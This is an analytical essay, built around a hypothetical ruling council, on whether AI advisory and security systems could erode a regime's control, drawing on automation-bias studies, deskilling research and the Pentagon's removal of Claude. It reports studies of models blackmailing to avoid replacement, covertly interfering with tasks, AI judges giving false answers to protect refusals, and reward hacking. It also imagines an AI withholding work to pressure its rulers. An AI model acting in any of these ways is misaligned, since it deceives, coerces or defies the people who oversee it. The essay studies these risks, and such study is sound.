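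Lawfare, in a legal commentary on the results, argues that the models' behavior is best understood through the threat of replacement and the incentives it creates, without claiming that the models have "true" intentions. A ruler threatened by his security system would likewise have to decide whether to give in before anyone settled whether the system had real intentions.

The obvious objection is that Anthropic contrived the scenarios. It closed off the honest alternatives, so blackmail looked like the only way for a model to protect its goals. It also revised the prompts to make two of its own models more likely to behave harmfully. The affair and the planned replacement appeared close together, which may have prompted models to use the affair to prevent the replacement. Fortune (2025) quoted Anthropic calling a setup "extremely contrived," but the phrase referred to a separate scenario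 in which a model could let the executive die. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use.

One comparison suggests that artificial tests could understate the problem. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was a test. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so this is weak evidence about real deployments. The experiments show that models could make threats under pressure, but not how often they would do so elsewhere.

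The council's case would also be less contrived than an office's. A security system that read the country's private messages would come across many secrets, possibly including the council's plans to replace the system.

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. In one experiment, Anthropic reduced the rate of harmful behaviour to zero by training a model on a small set of conversations in which it advised people about ethical dilemmas. This was surprising because the test required the model to act on its own rather than give advice. Some of the improvement may depend on models recognising that they are being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of that recognition, its blackmail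 rate rose from 0 to about 7 percent.

### Models that act for their own reasons

Lynch and colleagues, who include a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, also looked for new failures in models from six developers. In one simulation, a fictional AI team ordered models to help with an experiment that the models objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. The other 11 models concealed their interference in one of 220 runs, though each sometimes intervened openly. Gemini 3.1 Pro also remarked most often that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved differently than it would in a real job.

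Lynch and colleagues' experiment with AI judges is closer to the work of a security service. Companies use AI models to grade the behaviour of other models. In the experiment, the judges received 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction to help with either surveillance of citizens or experiments designed to distress AI systems. The judges had to record whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

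When judging transcripts that featured refusals, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6 percent of attempts if Lynch and colleagues told it that developers would use a "no" to train such refusals out of future models. The figure was 27.8 percent when they stated no consequence and 16.7 percent when they told it that developers would train against a "yes". The transcripts were the same each time, so the stated consequence must have influenced the answer. When the judge could formally decline to answer, it usually did, and its rate of wrong answers fell to 4.4 percent. Judges from other developers gave far fewer wrong answers, but the comparison is unfair because the transcripts featured refusals that Claude models tend to care about.

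An AI reviewer that gives a false answer to protect another system's refusal is pursuing an aim against its operator's instructions, so it is misaligned with the operator's intentions even if the aim is admirable. Suppose the council used one AI system to review another that had refused to track protesters. If the reviewer also objected to the order, it might record that the order had been carried out. The council would then have lost control of part of its police, even though neither system had demanded anything.

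These results make it a poor general assumption that present models have no aims. But they don't show that models keep a stable goal over years of work, which an AI would need to bargain patiently with a regime. Lynch and colleagues also deliberately searched for failures, and 20 runs are too few to rank the models.

### Doing a task too well

Much of the misbehaviour that evaluators find has little to do with power. The AI security company Gray Swan measures how often models engage in reward hacking, which means getting a high score without completing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A ruler should worry about a police system that cheats to meet its targets, but such a system may have no goal beyond a high score.

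More serious misbehaviour could also come from pursuing an assigned task too far. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock market listing, warned that models which write code, do research or test other models for safety might hide their misalignment, weaken human oversight or get into outside systems without permission. A model might break into an outside system to gain power, or only to finish its task.

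*Power-seeking* is behaviour by which an AI acquires or protects influence as a means to its goals. If the council told its system to stop a smuggling ring and the system broke into a foreign bank to trace the money, it would have gone too far in carrying out its task. If it then kept its access to the bank after the council closed the case, to use against the council later, it would be seeking power. The council could get some evidence of power-seeking by cancelling a task and watching whether the system gave up what it had gained, but a patient system might still comply while the task was unimportant.

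An AI can bargain with a regime without wanting power over it for its own sake. In Anthropic's leaking scenario, the models were safe from replacement and had no influence to gain at their company. Many still acted against it because they held on to an assigned goal after the company had changed direction. The council could create the same conflict by ordering its system to keep the provinces quiet at any cost. If the council decided five years later to negotiate with protesters, the system might see the talks as a threat to the task the council had given it and withhold the next patrol plan until the council called off the talks.

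## Do officials follow machine recommendations?

If an AI withheld its work until the council gave way, the council would know it was in a dispute. Control can shift without a dispute only if officials follow the system's recommendations, and the shift keeps growing only if they don't correct it. In the example of the drifting detention standard, officials moved 30 percent of the way towards each recommendation, but that figure was invented. Researchers have studied how real people respond to machine advice in police stations, job centres and experiments, but some of the best-known figures don't measure how far the machine changed anyone's mind.

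### What an acceptance rate leaves out

An acceptance rate doesn't show how many decisions a system changed. Suppose the council's system recommends detention or release in 100 cases, and police officers follow it in 95. If the officers would have made the same decision in 90 of those 95 cases without the system, it changed 5 decisions. If they would have done so in only 50, it changed 45.

| Cases in which officers would have agreed unaided | Cases in which they agreed after seeing the advice | Decisions changed | Share of disagreements in which officers gave way |
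|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95 | 0 | 0% |
| 90 | 95 | 5 | 50% |
| 50 | 95 | 45 | 90% |
| 40 | 80 | 40 | 67% |

The bottom row has the lowest acceptance rate, but the system changed far more decisions there than in the top two rows. If officers would have agreed with the system in *u* of 100 cases unaided, and agreed in *a* of them after seeing its advice, the system changed *a* − *u* decisions. That is (*a* − *u*)/(100 − *u*) of the cases where officers would otherwise have disagreed with it.

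This assumes that the advice never leads officers to reject a decision they would otherwise have made. Suppose officers would have agreed with the machine in 90 of 100 cases but rejected its advice in 2 of them because they resented it. To reach 95 acceptances, they must have followed advice they disagreed with in 7 of the other 10 cases, so the system changed 9 decisions.

Five changed decisions in 100 may matter a great deal if they all go in the same direction, as in the drifting standard, but much less if they partly cancel out.

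Officers' unaided answers can also change over time. After ten years, officers who have always worked with the system may agree with it in 95 cases before they see its advice. Comparing their answers before and after they see the advice would then show no influence, even though they learned their standard from the system. To detect that influence, the council would need officers who had never used the system, or a record of how officers decided similar cases before it arrived.

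### Police officers and job-centre clerks

Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer more of it. The score affects how they protect her. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers make occasional, discreet checks on women with the lowest scores, while women with the highest receive an alarm button.

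Spanish police officers reportedly keep VioGén's automatic score in 95 percent of cases, but it is unclear how many times anyone has measured this. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) presents the figure as a sign that an algorithm was making the decision. Eticas reverse engineered the system from outside after its offer of a free internal audit to the Spanish ministry came to nothing, and The Markup's *police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that the audit relied on limited data. AlgorithmWatch attributes the same percentage to a 2014 study. Spanish officials also gave a figure of about 95 percent to the New York Times, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. If the officials and auditors were repeating the 2014 result, all three sources rest on a single old measurement.

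AlgorithmWatch and The Markup both describe the officers' discretion as a power to raise a score. If officers can't lower one, an officer who thinks a score is too high has to leave it unchanged, and he appears in the statistics as agreeing with it.

The New York Times also found that in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the victims had scores of negligible or low risk. Officers had evidently failed to correct some terrible errors. But neither this finding nor the acceptance rate shows that officers would have judged the same cases better alone.

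Officials in Poland's job centres accepted the machine's recommendations at an even higher rate. In 2014 the government gave almost 350 job centres a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups. It turned 24 pieces of information, including age, disability and time out of work, into a score, which determined the help a person could apply for. The system put about a third of the unemployed in the group with the most serious difficulties, and in practice job centres offered them little. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling deprived unemployed people of the right to appeal.

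Clerks could reject the computer's result, but early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicate that they did so in just under 1 case in 100. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Yet in a government evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent said the system should change. Harari thought an algorithm needed the trust of a regime's leaders, but it may not need the trust of junior staff.

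Even so, the statistics probably understate how much freedom clerks had. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that many clerks treated the computer's answer as final, while others used it as one part of a wider assessment. Some adjusted the profile to suit the expectations of the person they were interviewing. The clerks entered the interview answers themselves, and for one question they had to choose among 22 obstacles to finding work. A clerk who picked the obstacle that led to the group she had in mind made the decision herself, but it counted as an acceptance in the statistics.

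*How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of the same system, examined why oversight varied. Earlier research had focused on the cognitive limitations that make people rely too much on machines, but in Poland, government policy, the organisation of the job centres, professional standards and the technology itself also affected how well staff could supervise the system. The council therefore could not assume that its own officers would behave like Spanish police or Polish clerks. Giving officers twice as long for each case might produce very different results from the same software.

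The Polish system also did not last, even though clerks almost always accepted its recommendations for five years. The national audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government had breached the constitution by deciding for itself what data to use. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019. The pressure to abandon it came largely from courts, auditors and campaigners, and a regime like the council's might not tolerate such pressure.

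### Experiments that record the unaided answer

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including city dwellers in China and Russia. Participants gave their own answer first, then saw advice and could change their minds. Horowitz and Kahn wanted to measure *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies, and *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence in its favour.

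Trusting a machine too much and wrongly rejecting its output can both kill people. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles failed. Three people died, partly because military practice favoured the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

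In the experiment, participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They practised on five pictures, then had either 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden. After most answers, they received a recommendation from an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer.

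Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was random, it should have contradicted them about half the time. If they changed their answers only when it did, they gave way in about 46 percent of disagreements. That is considerable influence, but the participants had little reason to trust their own judgment, since during practice they had identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of 5, barely better than guessing. An experienced police officer judging people in his own district might be much harder to persuade.

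When the adviser was extensively tested, participants changed their answers most often for a human analyst, but when it was still in testing, they changed them more often for the AI. The council's officers might therefore defer just as much to a respected human expert as to an AI.

Horowitz and Kahn also found that people with a moderate background in AI deferred to it most. With other factors held constant, they estimated that these people had a 25 percent chance of changing an answer after AI advice, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident. But they compared different people at one time, so the results do not show whether people become more or less deferential as they learn.

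The experiment took place in 2022, before most people had used a language model. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated it with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, they estimated that 8.3 percent of cadets followed the AI's advice when it was wrong, compared with 18.2 percent of the comparison group.

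Military training may explain the difference, since West Point teaches cadets about AI and about decisions with serious consequences. But the cadets also differed from the public in other ways. All were at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and had answered three years earlier. The cadets were also volunteers, who may have been unusually interested in the subject. In the new analysis, a person's background in AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. This does not support the earlier curve, but the test was weak because it used only 870 rounds and a model that allowed only for a steady rise or fall.

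Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when they believed the adviser had been through extensive testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Giving more weight to a tested adviser may be sensible, but it would also give influence to whoever certified the council's system as well tested.

Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, occurring in about 44 percent of rounds among cadets and 45 percent among the public. Both figures are probably much too high, because the study defined following the advice as changing one's answer to match it. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly and then received correct advice had nothing to change, but would seem to count as rejecting the advice. The number of rounds supports this reading. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice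 in about 44 percent of them, or about 520 rounds. The analysis includes 516, about twice as many as it would if it covered only rounds where the advice contradicted the cadet. The results for wrong advice are more reliable, because a person could adopt it only by abandoning a correct answer.

Neither experiment tested whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning, a limitation Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. This matters for a regime because an official who is good at rejecting bad recommendations may still never ask about the people a system left out.

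### What conversations with a language model show

Officials who use a language model often ask it open questions, and its answer may shape what they think the problem is. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this kind of influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They searched for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI. Claude models rated this potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 percent of these ratings came within one level of a human rater's, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

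Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software. Users often asked what to do or say, accepted a complete script and came back for the next step. In 0.018 percent of conversations, a user appeared to have acted against their own values, such as by sending a message the AI had drafted and regretting it. Sharma and colleagues think this figure is probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never tell the AI.

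These were private users, not officials, and a personal message is very different from an arrest list. The data also don't show what users would have done without Claude. For example, someone who asks whether to leave a partner and then leaves may have already decided to before asking.

How beliefs became distorted may matter more for a ruler than how often it happened. Claude rarely invented false information. More often it agreed too readily with what users already believed, including elaborate claims that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. It could similarly encourage a ruler who suspected his generals, as human courtiers have done for centuries. His suspicions would then have more influence over the regime, and he would lose control only in the sense that he was acting on a false picture of the country.

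Conversations with moderate or severe potential also received a higher share of positive ratings from users than average. A council that kept the AI system its members liked best might therefore choose one that agreed with them too often.

### Does deference grow with time?

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply from about June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. It also rose within the areas with the highest rates, so a shift towards personal topics cannot explain all of the increase. But people who rate conversations may differ from other users, and the mix of raters may have changed. As models improve, for example, users may rate fewer conversations to complain about simple mistakes, which would make troubling ones a larger share.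 Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to any one cause.

Older evidence suggests why deference might grow. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. An officer who has found no mistake in 500 recommendations has little reason to check the next one carefully. If so, improving the council's system would reduce errors but also make officers less likely to catch those that remained. The cadets' results suggest that training might counter this, but the experiment did not follow them over time.

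| Evidence | People studied | Records their answer before the advice? | Measures change over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén acceptance rate | Spanish police | No | No |
| AlgorithmWatch on job centres | Polish clerks | No | No |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Yes | No |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | Yes | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude users | No | Yes, but the people rating may have changed |

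The experiments show that advice can change decisions, and the field cases show that officials rarely override a system formally. None of these studies followed the same officials for several years while recording what they would have decided alone. The claim that officials defer more over time is therefore plausible but unproven.

The experiments may also misstate how much officials would defer. Participants who give their own answer first might be reluctant to abandon it, whereas an official who sees the machine's answer first may never form a view. But participants in an online survey lose nothing by accepting bad advice, and an officer who knows the people involved might resist it more strongly.

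### The autocrat's calibration dilemma

Rulers have their own reasons to distrust these systems. In their article on authoritarian AI, Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that a regime looking for opponents has to choose between two kinds of error. A prediction system scores each person, and someone must set the threshold above which a person counts as a risk. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also many innocent people, whose treatment can provoke a backlash, while a high one lets more opponents escape. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better AI can't remove it, because real threats are rare, citizens change their behaviour to avoid detection and officials distort the data.

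Suppose the council scans a million people, ten of whom are plotting against it. At a low threshold, the system flags nine of the plotters and 10,000 innocent people. At a high one, it flags five plotters and 500 innocent people. The council's 50 analysts each work 40 hours a week, and the system produces a new list every week. The analysts could spend about four hours on each flagged person at the high threshold, but only 12 minutes at the low one.

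Anastasopoulos and Lian describe the same problem as a choice about how much autonomy to give the system. Human checks prevent some mistakes but create a backlog, which starts to erode the speed that made AI attractive. If a regime insists on speed, analysts may therefore routinely approve the machine's output without particularly trusting it, much as Polish clerks approved profiles because they lacked time. The United States military already uses fewer people for some decisions. Kahn and colleagues report that one army corps, using the military's Maven Smart System, matched the targeting performance of an Iraq war operation with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The comparison does not show how often those 20 people rejected the system's output.

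The dilemma can also make a regime unstable. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "threshold whiplash" for cycles in which a government tightens control, provokes a backlash and then abruptly loosens it. Their main example is China's zero-covid policy. Local officials enforced lockdowns rigidly for nearly three years, with the help of the Health Code. Protests broke out nationwide in November 2022, and on 7 December the central government announced its most sweeping relaxation of restrictions since the pandemic began. It also detained or pressured some of the protesters.

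Local officials had applied the lockdown rules strictly, but top leaders could still abandon the rules within weeks. This counts against the idea that strict local obedience deprives rulers of control. The test is imperfect because leaders had chosen the lockdowns themselves rather than on an algorithm's recommendation. They also acted after protests had shown them how unpopular the policy was. A faction whose AI prevented protests would not get that warning.

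### Clerks who fear overriding and rulers who need not

A junior official may follow a machine because disagreeing with it is dangerous. At the council's low threshold, only about one flagged person in 1,100 is a plotter. An analyst who cleared everyone on the list would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But he might go to prison if he cleared a plotter, while nothing would happen to him if he confirmed an innocent person. He would therefore confirm every name, even if he understood how unreliable the list was. He would have a reason to clear people only if confirming an innocent person were more than about 1/1,100 as bad for him as clearing a plotter.

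If a judge obeys the AI because he fears the council's punishments, we can't infer his opinion of the AI from his obedience. His obedience might even be a sign that the council has more control. Suppose the council ordered the courts to flag every sentence that differed by more than 20 percent from the AI's recommendation, and required the judge to explain each one to a superior. Most judges would soon stay within the limit. If the council had chosen the recommended sentences, it would control the courts more closely than before. If it had never examined them, control would have passed from the judges to whatever determined the recommendations, such as old records or an engineer's choices.

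Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction about armies. If senior officers write standing orders that tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with those officers, not with the soldiers' automation bias. They mention Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to help identify targets in Gaza. Early reports claimed that operators had only seconds to approve a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong and argue that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. If so, commanders well above the operators made the most important decision.

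The ruler himself has no superior who will punish him for overriding the machine. He would lose control in the way Harari imagines only if he accepted its recommendations because he believed them, had no alternative or never checked them. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that precise-looking figures can tempt leaders to mistake measurement for knowledge, but they don't measure how often leaders do this. They also cite research showing that people become less willing to defer to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. This would protect a ruler only from mistakes he could see. He would quickly hear about a failed prediction that ended in a riot, but he might never hear about a capable governor the system had passed over, or about officials who changed their reports to satisfy it.

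Public praise for such systems is poor evidence that rulers trust them. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that autocrats benefit when citizens believe AI sees everything, because people then censor themselves even when nobody is watching. They call this the "panopticon bluff," after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which one guard could observe any inmate at any time. In an article from the University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, Anastasopoulos says that much of AI's value to such leaders comes from this perception. A ruler could therefore praise a system in public while privately checking everything it told him.

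China's rules for online platforms suggest that its leaders do not trust algorithms without checking them. Companies must report significant changes to the recommendation systems they register, and major updates can trigger security reviews. But these rules cover algorithms that influence the public, and leaders may be less careful with a system that advises them personally, particularly if its advice is what they want to hear.

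The council could measure deference to the system with little effort. In a random sample of cases each month, officers would write down their decisions before seeing the system's recommendation. For appointments, council members could name their preferred governor before seeing the list of three. Comparing these initial choices with the final decisions would show how many the system changed and in which direction. But officers would have to believe that they wouldn't be punished for disagreeing, and a council that had punished them for it for years might struggle to convince them.

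## Can a ruler take control back from an AI that does not resist?

Suppose the council takes those monthly samples, learns that the system has been changing a third of its appointments, and decides to choose its governors itself. An AI with no goals would not resist, so the council should be able to replace it. Davidson raises this objection in an online discussion, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He is puzzled by the claim that people could never coordinate to rein in AI systems that weren't seeking power. He also expects any such loss of control to happen slowly enough for people to study it and respond as it develops.

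Anyone who thinks the council could still be unable to replace the AI has to explain why. Replacement might cost too much. The people who used to do the work might have lost the skill, or rivals might strike during the changeover. The council might also never learn that anything was wrong.

### A price that rises every year

Suppose a ruler values regaining control of his security service at 30, and the burden of replacing the AI, on the same scale, is 10 on the day he installs it. That burden grows by 8 a year as former officers find other careers and offices redesign their work around the system, so after *t* years it is 10 + 8*t*.

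| Years since adoption | Cost of leaving | Value of regaining control | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 1 | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| 2 | 26 | 30 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 34 | 30 | −4 |
| 5 | 50 | 30 | −20 |

Removing the AI is worthwhile for the ruler only during the first two and a half years. After that, a sensible ruler keeps it, even though he would rather be without it and it has not resisted him. Resistance would only bring that date forward. If it added 6 to his losses from removal throughout, removal would stop being worthwhile after 21 months instead of 30.

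The ruler would gain most by leaving early, but he may have little control to regain then. Suppose the value of the control he has lost starts at zero and grows by 5 a year, as the detention standard drifts and the system's candidates fill more posts. His loss is 25 after five years and 50 after ten, while the harm he would suffer by leaving is 50 after five years and 90 after ten. He has plenty of time to understand the problem, as Davidson expects, but leaving would never do him more good than harm. If the loss grew by 10 a year instead, it would exceed the harm from leaving after five years, and he should then leave.

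Some leaders might accept this knowingly. Another participant in the discussion imagines them agreeing to let their AI take over in a hundred years if they can be rich and powerful until then. An elderly dictator might accept the same deal for only ten years.

The example assumes that the cost keeps rising at the same rate. If it levelled off at 28, leaving would always be worthwhile. Progress in AI could also make it easier to move to a different AI, since a newer system might convert the old one's files in a weekend, while the cost of returning to human officers kept rising. The evidence on these two ways of leaving points in different directions.

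### How the Pentagon replaced its AI

In 2026 the United States Department of Defense ordered its commanders to remove Anthropic's Claude from its networks. Claude was the first AI model the department had allowed on classified military networks, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Anthropic wanted explicit bans on its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, but the department insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. When talks failed, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes a memo of 6 March that gave commanders 180 days to remove the company's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. The memo allowed exemptions only for critical work that had no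 viable alternative.

A source close to the defence company Palantir says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that taking out one model and installing another is simple. The work that people had built around Claude was harder to transfer to a new model. Palantir's Maven targeting system relied on prompts and workflows that developers had written with Claude's coding tool. The head of one contractor told Military Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Others delayed the switch, or prepared to return to Claude because they expected the dispute to end.

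Even so, the department largely got its way. Vincent (2026) reported on 11 September, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the migration was close to complete, slightly past the memo's deadline but much faster than the contractor had feared. Anthropic challenged its designation in court and lost, as Croxton (2026) reported two weeks later in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. The known resistance came from people, namely a company defending its position and users who liked the product. One official said staff complied because nobody wanted to end a career over it.

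This is good evidence for Davidson's side, but the council would find it harder to leave its supplier than the department did. Anthropic had announced its defence contract only in July 2025, and competitors were ready to take over. The department also replaced one AI with others, so it was no less dependent on AI afterwards. If the council's trouble came from a gap in its records, a new system that learned from the same records would probably cause the same trouble. To find the gap, the council would need people who could judge cases for themselves.

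### What happens to unused skills

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recounts a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of clinics where AI that highlights possible growths had become routine. When doctors there worked without the AI, they found an adenoma in 22.4 percent of examinations, down from 28.4 percent before the AI was introduced.

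Other doctors dispute what this means. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists their objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study covered only 19 doctors. The number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled.

A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 percent of examinations before they used AI and 27.2 percent afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. Less experienced doctors showed no significant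 change either, once the analysis allowed for differences between patients. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end, five did better and two stayed about the same.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because Budzyń's team tested doctors who were still using AI with other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be temporary, in which case the council's officers might recover soon after it turned the system off. But some of the less experienced Norwegians performed very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. All 13 also kept examining patients throughout, whereas the council's officers have stopped policing altogether.

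Not using a skill at all seems to be worse. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which people had lost almost no skill just after training, but about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then do worse than about 92 percent of people fresh from training. Mental skills faded about twice as fast as physical ones, so the council's former analysts would probably lose their ability sooner than its patrol officers.

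How people use AI also affects how well they work without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) draws on several years of practice records and finds that people who used AI as a substitute for their own work came to perform differently, where rules prohibited AI, from people who used it as a complement. They had chosen their own habits, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes an experiment with students that avoids this problem. Students who practised with ordinary GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower on later exams without it, but a version that gave hints instead of answers removed the decline. The council could ask its system to work in the same way, though this would slow its decisions.

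*The enrichment paradox* also proposes a threshold beyond which dependence on AI becomes irreversible. This is speculative, because the rates of skill loss in its model differ by a factor of about 25 between fields, and none of them comes from policing. Dependence can become irreversible more simply if a ruler does what the council did, letting its officers retire and training nobody to replace them. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) points to an early sign of this in the wider economy. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent in relative terms between October 2022 and September 2025. The paper adds that the evidence does not show any whole profession losing its expertise.

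### Why a careful organisation might let skill decline

Such losses can happen even when an organisation foresees them. Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses an automated checker and human reviewers to find errors, and that knows its reviewers will lose skill without practice. As the checker improves, extra human skill catches fewer additional errors, so the organisation has less reason to pay for practice. In their numerical illustration, an organisation with the best checker finds 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8 percent for one with the weakest. When the checker first fails, the organisation with the best checker, which has stopped paying for routine practice, finds 21.5 percent of errors, while the other finds 75 percent.

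These figures come from a model, not a real workplace. The modelled organisation starts rebuilding at once, and the difference shrinks to 6 points within ten periods. A council facing an uprising might not have that long. It could catch more of its opponents immediately by lowering its standard of suspicion, but it would also arrest more innocent people as false alarms increased. In the illustration, accepting false alarms in 20 percent of harmless cases instead of 5 percent raises detection from 21.5 to 50.6 percent.

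Retraining that starts after the failure comes too late because new training takes time to add capability. Suppose the council needs the equivalent of 100 fully capable officers, loses 10 percent of their remaining capability each month, and must wait until the fourth month for new training to count. It has to begin with the equivalent of about 137 officers, which falls to 123 after one month, 111 after two, and 100 after three. A council that begins with exactly 100 falls short in the first month, even if it opens the academies on the day of the failure.

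### Rivals during the changeover

Fortune (2026) reported that the military went on using Claude in the war against Iran after President Trump had ordered the government to stop. His order gave the Pentagon six months to phase the system out. The Pentagon called Claude a security risk but still preferred it to a gap in the middle of a war. This shows that leaders take the danger of a changeover seriously, but it doesn't show that an enemy would have exploited the changeover.

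A dictator may have more to fear from rivals at home. In the episodes that Croissant and colleagues studied, most rulers who lost office despite an obedient army did so under pressure from their own coalition. Suppose the council's head normally faces a 1 percent chance of a successful coup each month, and a 4 percent chance while his security service is changing systems. A six-month changeover would raise his risk over that period from about 6 to about 22 percent. If staying in office is worth 200 to him, the extra risk lowers his expected payoff by about 32. That alone exceeds the 30 he would gain by taking control back.

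He could lower the risk by running the old and new systems side by side until the new one was shown to work, or by converting one province at a time. Both would cost more and take longer. He could also keep the timetable secret, but the engineers and the new supplier would have to know it, and any of them might sell it.

This obstacle supports a narrower claim than the other three. It can keep a ruler stuck with an AI that has no goals, but only if some people want power.

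### A ruler who does not know he should leave

The exit calculation assumed that the ruler knew what regaining control was worth. If his information comes through the AI, he may believe it is worth 5 when the true figure is 30. He would then decide against it even at the initial cost of 10. The rising cost alone would leave him two and a half years to act, but this mistake can stop him from the first day. The gap in the detention records is enough to make the system's reports look reassuring, even if nobody lies to him.

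Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, discusses a model that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Daily use did not expose how weak the model was. Outside researchers tested it and found that, given one patient who develops sepsis and one who doesn't, it ranks the first as higher risk only 63 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. A doctor at the bedside can see when a warning plainly contradicts a patient's condition, but can't see from any single patient a weakness spread over thousands of cases. Council members are in a worse position than the doctor because they never meet the people the system assesses.

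The same example also suggests a way out. The researchers could expose the model because they had independent records of who had developed sepsis. The council could send inspectors to 20 police stations, chosen at random, to count the detainees and read their files. That would cost little and would not require replacing anything. Inspection works less well where no independent record can exist. Nobody can look up how well the 3,997 rejected candidates for governor would have governed. (An honest AI adviser might also warn the ruler, if he could get one and would listen.)

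### Kings who kept the title

Kulveit answered Davidson with the example of Britain, where officials do many things in the King's name that he has not decided. The tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and its predecessors have collected customs since about the 13th century. Early kings had a large say in these taxes and could spend the proceeds, but the present King does neither.

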